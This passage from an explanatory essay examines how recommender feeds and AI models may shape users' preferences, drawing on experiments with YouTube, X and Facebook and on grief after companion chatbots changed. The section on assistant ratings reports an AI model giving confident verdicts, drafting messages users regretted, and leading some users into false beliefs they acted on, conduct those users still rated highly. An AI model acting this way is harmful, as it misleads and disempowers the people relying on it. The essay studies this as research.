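Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so it is not known how long the change in feelings lasted. They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warns against generalising the size of the effect from such users during a heated election. The expert also thinks the result helps to reconcile earlier findings, because experiments that only adjust how much people see of each side often have little effect, while this one targeted animosity. Targeting animosity may also explain why hostility changed in this experiment but not in the one on X's own algorithm, which changed the mix of posts in many ways at once.

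### Bots that copy real viewers

Audits measure what a platform shows people. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, the algorithm amplified posts from far-left friends by about 22% for far-left participants, though with only 51 such participants, the true figure could plausibly be between 5% and 43%. Such findings don't establish that anyone's opinions changed, or that participants would have read anything different if left to choose for themselves.

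Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply the missing comparison. They picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a large panel of Americans. Thirty-two came from viewers of mostly centrist news and 93 from viewers of far-right content, whom they deliberately over-represented because such viewers are rare.

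For each history they ran four bots with their own YouTube accounts. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each. Then they split up. One went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others ignored the person and followed a rule: play the top recommendation beside the video, pick one of those recommendations at random, or pick at random from the homepage. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel, and defined

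preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched.

Under all three rules, people watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have led them to. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content and small for centrist viewers. An additional experiment with viewers of far-left content gave similar results.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019, leads viewers to extremes they would not otherwise choose. An audit described in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with it. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. Both findings could be true, because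 a recommender can offer partisan videos that are still less partisan than the ones its users pick for themselves.

But the formula counts as "preference" whatever the recommender does not explain during those 60 videos. Suppose someone applied it to Ana a year after her feed began. She chooses clips 55 times in her next 60 choices, while a bot that follows the feed's top recommendation watches clips 45 times. The method would attribute the extra ten to Ana's preference even if the feed had created that preference, because the bots start from a history that the feed has already influenced. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that users' preferences and a platform's design form a feedback loop. Their method compares the two at one stage of the loop and does not show how the user reached that stage.

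To measure harm to Ana on the counterfactual account, we need to know what she would be like if she had not used the feed. The rule-following bots also differ from this missing comparison because they come closer to showing what the feed does when Ana isn't using it.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. After 30 to 40 more videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the bot had started with 30 far-right videos or 120. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 more videos, and they lasted longer for bots that had started with 120.

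If Ana's feed worked like this, it would soon offer her articles again once she started reading them. But the bots switched because the researchers told them to, whereas Ana would first have to want to read articles. A bot has no tastes that a year of clips could change, so this method can measure how long someone's old habits affect a platform's recommendations, but not how long she would keep those habits.

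The study also has practical limits. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, the histories came only from desktop computers, and every video from a channel received the same political score.

### Twenty minutes of one-sided recommendations

To test whether recommendations change people's opinions, Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations on either gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, each person watched an opening video and then chose the next video from four recommendations, up to four times. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

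With one-sided recommendations, the liberal share of the videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. However, Liu and colleagues calculate that choosing at random would have produced a change of about 12 points, because the one-sided recommendations included more videos of one kind. The change in viewing is therefore not evidence that preferences changed, although it would have looked like a change in taste in a viewing log from the site.

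Opinions hardly moved. The three experiments produced only two significant effects, both on opinions about the minimum wage in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. The biased writing assistants moved people more, by about an eighth of the scale in a single task, perhaps because people engage more with an argument they write than with one they watch.

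In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, with no choice of what to watch next. The sequence either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect, but moderates did respond to whether the sequence was liberal or conservative. The survey could therefore detect persuasion, which makes the null results more informative.

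The average session lasted 23 minutes, so it is hard to know what the results imply for years of viewing. An effect of 0.03 would never accumulate over daily sessions if it wore off by the next morning, but if none of it wore off, a month of daily sessions would move someone almost from one end of the scale to the other. Both are hard to believe, and one session cannot show where between them the truth lies. The recommendations also did not use each viewer's history, so the experiment did not test the kind of personalisation found in Ana's feed. Liu and colleagues state that they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of susceptible people.

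A longer experiment they cite, by Haroon and colleagues, had a similar outcome among more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging the users had no observable effect on how much news they watched. Playing balanced news videos in the background to nudge the recommender led them to watch more news, but did not detectably change their attitudes.

### From politics to taste

The political experiments offer only indirect evidence on Ana's case, which concerns what someone enjoys. In the most relevant one, on X, posts from entertainment accounts were 9 percentage points more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less likely. This resembles a move from articles to clips. Yet after seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on followed no greater share of entertainment accounts than people who had not.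 Following is a crude measure of taste, since someone can enjoy clips every night without following whoever made them, but it did detect a change in politics over the same period.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also repeated their comparison using the videos' popularity instead of their politics. The recommender did not consistently lead the bots to videos that were more or less popular than those the real viewers chose.

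Shops and streaming services have far more data on taste than this, but most of it records behaviour, which is hard to interpret. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. Companies that count such clicks have credited recommenders with roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity and revenue. But someone who needs gloves may well need a hat too, and might have searched for one anyway. The click would then be evidence of a want that the recommender did not create and was not needed to satisfy.

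The same difficulty affects measures of how varied people's choices are. Suppose a listener plays ten kinds of music in January and three in December. A recommender could have produced this record by narrowing her taste, or by finding her three favourites sooner than she could have. In the second case, her taste hasn't changed and she spends less time on songs she dislikes.

A streaming service could separate these explanations by giving a random half of its new subscribers personalised recommendations for a year, then offering everyone the same catalogue in the same order. If the two groups still chose differently, the recommendations would have changed something in the people. The service would also need to ask how much each group enjoyed its choices, because people can keep choosing something out of habit after they stop enjoying it. Filling in the lower row of Ana's table would require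 both kinds of data.

### Which outcomes moved

The positive and null results mostly concern different outcomes or different changes to the feed, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Outcome | Where it moved | Where it did not detectably move |
|---|---|---|
| Time and activity on the platform | Fell on Facebook and Instagram with the algorithm off; on X, fewer people cut back with it on | X, when hostile posts moved up or down |
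| Choice of videos | Followed the menu on the YouTube-like site | – |
| Followed accounts | More conservative activists on X with the algorithm on | X with the algorithm off; share of entertainment accounts |
| Opinions on current issues | X with the algorithm on | X with it off; Facebook and Instagram with it off; nearly all groups on the YouTube-like site |
| Feelings about the other party | X, when hostile posts moved up or down | X with the algorithm on or off |
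| Party loyalty | – | X with the algorithm on or off |
| Mood and life satisfaction | Anger and sadness while scrolling, when hostile posts moved up or down | Emotions in the survey after that experiment; life satisfaction with X's algorithm on or off |

Behaviour changed most readily, since a feed changes what users can click on. Opinions on particular issues changed less, and party loyalty did not change at all. A feed could plausibly shift tastes in entertainment within weeks if people hold them as loosely as opinions about the week's news. If those tastes are more like party loyalty, the shift might take years, and none of these experiments would have detected it.

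A null result should also be read with its margin of error. In the first of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the data rule out an effect on conservatives' opinions of more than 0.04 on the study's scale, which is informative about the effect of one session. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment found no clear change in how often people reposted, but this is weaker evidence of no effect. The rate was 1.07% among those who saw more hostile posts and 0.52% in the control group, so the estimates may have been too noisy to detect a real difference.

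### Control groups with years of use behind them

Nearly everyone in these experiments had already used the platform or others like it. That makes it hard to estimate what an unshaped user would be like, and the direction of the experiment matters a great deal.

Suppose the feed has already retrained a large group of users just like Ana, raising their rating of clips from 3 to 9, so the true effect is 6. An experimenter then switches the feed off for a random half of them. If a share *r* of the change wears off before the final survey, that half will rate clips at 9 − 6*r* while the other half still rates them at 9, and the experimenter will report an effect of 6*r*. If a third of the change wears off, she will report 2. If none of it does, she will report zero, as she would if the feed had never influenced anybody.

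An experiment that switches a feed off therefore measures only the influence that reverses during the experiment. The longer the influence lasts, the more the experiment underestimates it. Piccardi and colleagues found warmer feelings after only a week with fewer hostile posts, so some of a feed's effects seem to fade quickly. For opinions on current issues, the results from X suggest that *r* is near zero over seven weeks.

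Switching a feed on avoids this problem if the experimenter can find people it has not yet influenced. Users of X's chronological feed were the closest available, but Twitter had introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, and some of them had probably used it before turning it off. They may still have been following accounts it had shown them. Suppose users like Ana in such a control group already rated clips at 5 because they had used the feed before. Switching it on would raise the rating to 9, and the experimenter would report an effect of 4 when the full effect was 6. She would also mistake 5 for the rating of a user the feed had never influenced.

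People with no history on any platform are mostly children. Their tastes change quickly even without a feed, which makes a control group even more necessary. But few parents or ethics committees would agree to assign children to years of a feed to study its effects.

A feed can also affect a control group whose members never use it. Liu and colleagues point out that the people who make videos respond to incentives, and that experiments like theirs hold the supply of videos largely fixed. If feeds reward clips, writers may give up long articles and make clips instead. Switching off Ana's feed would then leave her with fewer good articles than she would have had in a world without such feeds, and her friends would still talk about clips. An experiment that assigns feeds to individuals can at best estimate the effect of one user going without the feed while everyone else keeps it. Her 7 for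 an evening of articles might apply to a world in which nobody had a feed.

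## What users report about their own changed preferences

Researchers can ask Ana whether she minds how the feed changed her preferences, though they can't interview a version of her who never had one. She might regret the change and wish she still read in the evenings, or she might approve of it. She might also approve only because the feed changed what she approves of, which is hard to detect without knowing what she thought beforehand.

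### Posts that people read but don't ask for

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from Twitter's feed, which ranked posts by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one.

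Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political posts it chose less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices also made them angrier and more anxious, and a little happier. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so extra time is a poor sign of approval.

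Someone who sees political posts she doesn't want is worse off by her current preferences, so her case is easier than Ana's. The survey covered only what users wanted at the time. If Ana had taken it a year after her feed began, she would have said she wanted a clip, and her answer would not have shown that she once valued clips at 3.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's twenty or so posts by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and posts attacking the reader's own side. It kept about as many attacks on the other side as before. Giving people what they ask for may please them without broadening their views.

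Asking users about their values might reveal more than asking them about single posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed by posts in 715 American users' feeds with the values those users said they held. They trace the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. Basic values probably change more slowly than a taste for clips, so users' stated values may still reflect what they cared about before a feed influenced them, though imperfectly, since a feed can change values too.

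### People who stay but would rather leave

Economists have looked for regret by measuring what people will pay for or give up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users reported slightly higher well-being than the control group. They also used Facebook less after the experiment and put a lower price on access to it.

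This suggests that some of their earlier attachment depended on habit. But a month away also influences what people want, and someone who has adjusted to life without Facebook may undervalue it. If Ana spent a month without clips and then said she didn't need them, we would have a second opinion from her, but it would still be the opinion of someone a system had influenced.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people a tool for limiting their own future phone use, which they used to cut back. Setting a limit is stronger evidence of unwanted use than saying in a survey that one spends too long online, because the limit restricts what one can do later. But it mostly reveals a problem of self-control, since a person who locks an app at midnight still has the same preferences, on reflection, that she had before.

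In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want for leaving TikTok or Instagram for a month. Students typically wanted to be paid if they were the only one leaving, but many would have paid to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included.

These students' preferences may never have changed. They would rather nobody used the platform, but while everyone else does, they don't want to miss out. On the counterfactual account, the platform benefits such a student compared with leaving by herself, but harms her compared with a world without it. Her continued use shows only that she prefers staying to leaving by herself.

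### Thumbs up for an assistant

Assistants collect users' approval directly through buttons for rating a conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really hers, or act against her values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

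Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns*, puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a typical case, a user asked whether her partner was manipulative, Claude gave a confident verdict, and she accepted it. Users usually asked for such verdicts and seldom disputed them.

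These rates are approximate. Another Claude model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when the transcript suggested that the user had actually made a value judgment or taken an action that was not their own. Some users sent a romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

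That drop in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give low ratings.

The result for false beliefs is more informative. Users who adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still rated their conversations above average, and most went on believing it. Some had lost money, ended relationships or got into legal trouble. We can tell that their approval is misleading because there is evidence of harm besides what they say, as there was for the malnourished widows who called their health good.

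### Changes that leave no regret

Of the three kinds of distortion, Ana's case is closest to a distorted value judgment. Sharma and colleagues confirmed no cases of this kind in the December conversations. They warn against concluding that none occurred, because they could confirm a case only when the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation.

Suppose an assistant changes the values of 100 users. Thirty notice and complain, and the other 70 fully adopt the new values. Counting complaints would identify only 30 of the 100 cases. If the assistant were more persuasive and all 100 users fully adopted the new values, there would be no complaints. A low complaint rate is therefore consistent with either very little influence or very thorough influence.

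Sharma and colleagues' definition also assumes there is a fact about which values are really the user's own. It covers deep principles that guide someone across many situations and excludes shallow preferences, so a taste in evening entertainment may fall outside their study. If a user's principles had changed, we would still have to decide whether the old ones or the new ones were hers.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. The ratings therefore need not be a product of shaping. Someone worn out by a long quarrel can reasonably want help with what to say, and may have wanted it before she ever used an assistant. To distinguish her approval from approval that the assistant created, researchers would have to ask people about a change before and after it happens.

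| Beforehand, she | Afterwards, she | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes the change | Is glad of it | Approval that the change did not produce, unless something had already shaped her |
| Objects to the change | Is glad of it | Approval that the change may have produced |
| Welcomes the change | Regrets it | The change went worse than she expected |
| Objects to the change | Regrets it | Regret that she could foresee |

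Ana probably belongs in the second row, if she would have objected. Ratings of finished conversations fill in only the middle column. Even with both columns filled in, her place in the second row would not show that her later approval was mistaken, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

A company that trained its assistant on thumbs-up ratings alone would reward the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. Companies often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 invented prompts. Selecting the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates barely changed how often answers were disempowering. The model did better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it gave users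 little protection.

### Grief when a companion changes

Users sometimes discover how much they want something when a company takes it away. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. Replika, a companion app, abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. ChatGPT moved to the model GPT-5 in August 2025, and users reportedly found the new model colder and less flattering.

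In the 30 days after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts expressing such loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health. De Freitas cautions that the study measured language and did not diagnose anyone, and that people who post on Reddit may be unusually heavy users.

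The pattern extends beyond these two products. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose on Reddit immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse when users had less support through the transition. Yet Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

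These users' grief is evidence of approval, since they wanted their companions back. It is also evidence that the change hurt them, and we can count that harm without choosing between old and new preferences. Suppose Ana's feed changes her tastes and shows her clips for a hundred evenings. She gains 2 an evening, or 200 in total. The company then removes the clips, and her tastes do not change back. She now has only articles, which she values at 4 instead of 7, so she loses 3 an evening. After sixty-seven evenings without clips, she is worse off overall than if she had never had the feed, even though we scored every evening by her preferences at the time.

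A new desire that only one company can satisfy therefore carries a risk that a user who is content today may not have considered. But grief at losing a companion does not show that having one was bad. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can give people real security and support, and someone who was very lonely before may have started much lower than Ana's 7. Grief also does not show that the company was wrong to make the change, since a less flattering assistant may be better for people who miss the flattery.

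Some protests were about having no say in a change rather than about loss. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of posts objecting to the removal of GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users preferred to GPT-5. Users who wrote more strongly about having the switch forced on them were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment. They were not clearly more likely to express grief or attachment, which appeared in 13% to 17% of posts however coercive the writers thought the switch was. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people can distinguish losing something they love from having no say. Ana could object to having no say even if she loves her clips.

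Direct surveys of companion users provide limited evidence about regret. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes one survey of 827 users, who widely acknowledged a risk of dependency, and another of 283 people with mental health problems, some of whom reported regret, overreliance or social withdrawal. Users can acknowledge a risk without regretting the product, and a list of bad experiences does not show how common each one is. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* adds that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

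### Predictions that make themselves true

Companies often defend recommenders by saying that the systems work out what people like and then offer it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this is a claim about welfare, because it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) makes a related criticism from within the field, that researchers treat preferences as stable and judge systems by accuracy, even though preferences are noisy and depend on context.

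Preference shaping worsens the problem because it can make predictions come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term "performativity" for a prediction's influence on the thing it predicts. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) observes that such systems steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others.

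Suppose Ana's feed predicts that she will love clips and fills her screen with them, and a year later she does love them. If it had predicted that she would keep loving articles and had shown her those first, that prediction would probably have come true too. Either way, the company could report that the feed had predicted her preferences correctly. The accuracy of the prediction therefore cannot show that she is better off loving clips than articles.

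The best reply is that a recommender can be worth having without a complete theory of welfare. Nobody can look through millions of songs or videos, and most people would surely prefer their current recommendations to a random list. Companies also don't have to rely on clicks. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already use predictions of how users would answer survey questions about individual posts in ranking. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) proposes going further by keeping prediction but aiming it explicitly at social welfare.

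This reply works well for the many recommendations that help people find what they would have loved anyway. It also answers part of the complaint about choice and preference, because a survey can reveal that someone watches what she doesn't want. It doesn't answer the complaint about shaping, because Ana would rate clips highly in any survey. A designer who aims at Ana's welfare instead still has to say what it consists of.

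### When instructions and behaviour conflict

Users can increasingly tell a feed what they want. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta announced controls in October 2026 that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but that the system combines these instructions with its existing signals.

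If a feed combines users' written instructions with their taps, it's unclear what happens when the two conflict. Suppose Ana writes on Sunday that she wants articles and no clips, and then taps clips all week. If the feed counts her instruction as equal to twenty taps, her twenty-first tap outweighs it, and she may never learn that the instruction stopped working.

Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for as long as the user asked, unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related item should not cancel it. Trattner would let softer requests, such as "show less", adapt to the user's behaviour, provided the platform explains what they mean. People should also be able to suspend one interest without losing the others, and to find out what will replace it.

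The case for trusting behaviour is that people can easily ask for things they won't use. Many people like to think of themselves as readers, and Ana might ask for articles and then ignore them. If her tastes really have changed, obeying her would also make her less satisfied, since an evening of articles is now worth 4 to her and an evening of clips 9. Even if she grew to love articles as much as before, an evening of them would be worth only 7, so satisfaction alone never favours obeying her.

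There is still good reason to follow the user's instruction. A tap can mean enjoyment, boredom or alarm, as Trattner's example of someone reading about a friend's suspected illness shows. When the user gives an instruction, she expresses a meta-preference about how the system should treat her, and she can revise it if it turns out badly. If she keeps tapping the few clips that reach her, the feed could ask whether she still wants the pause, but it should not decide that for her.

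A general reset protects users less than its name suggests. After a reset on Instagram, personalisation starts again from what the user does next. A reset would clear what the system had learned about Ana's tastes, but she would still have them, and the system would learn them again from her first few evenings of tapping. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects.

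Controls mainly help people who regret a change or want to steer the next one. A user who is glad of her new tastes will ask for more of the same, and many people never open the settings, which is why Trattner says that controls cannot replace safe defaults. A platform could reach some of these users by asking new members how they would like their tastes to develop and showing them their answers a year later. Ana might see that she had hoped to keep up her reading and decide that she no longer cares, but she would at least be comparing her evenings with something she wrote before the feed changed her.
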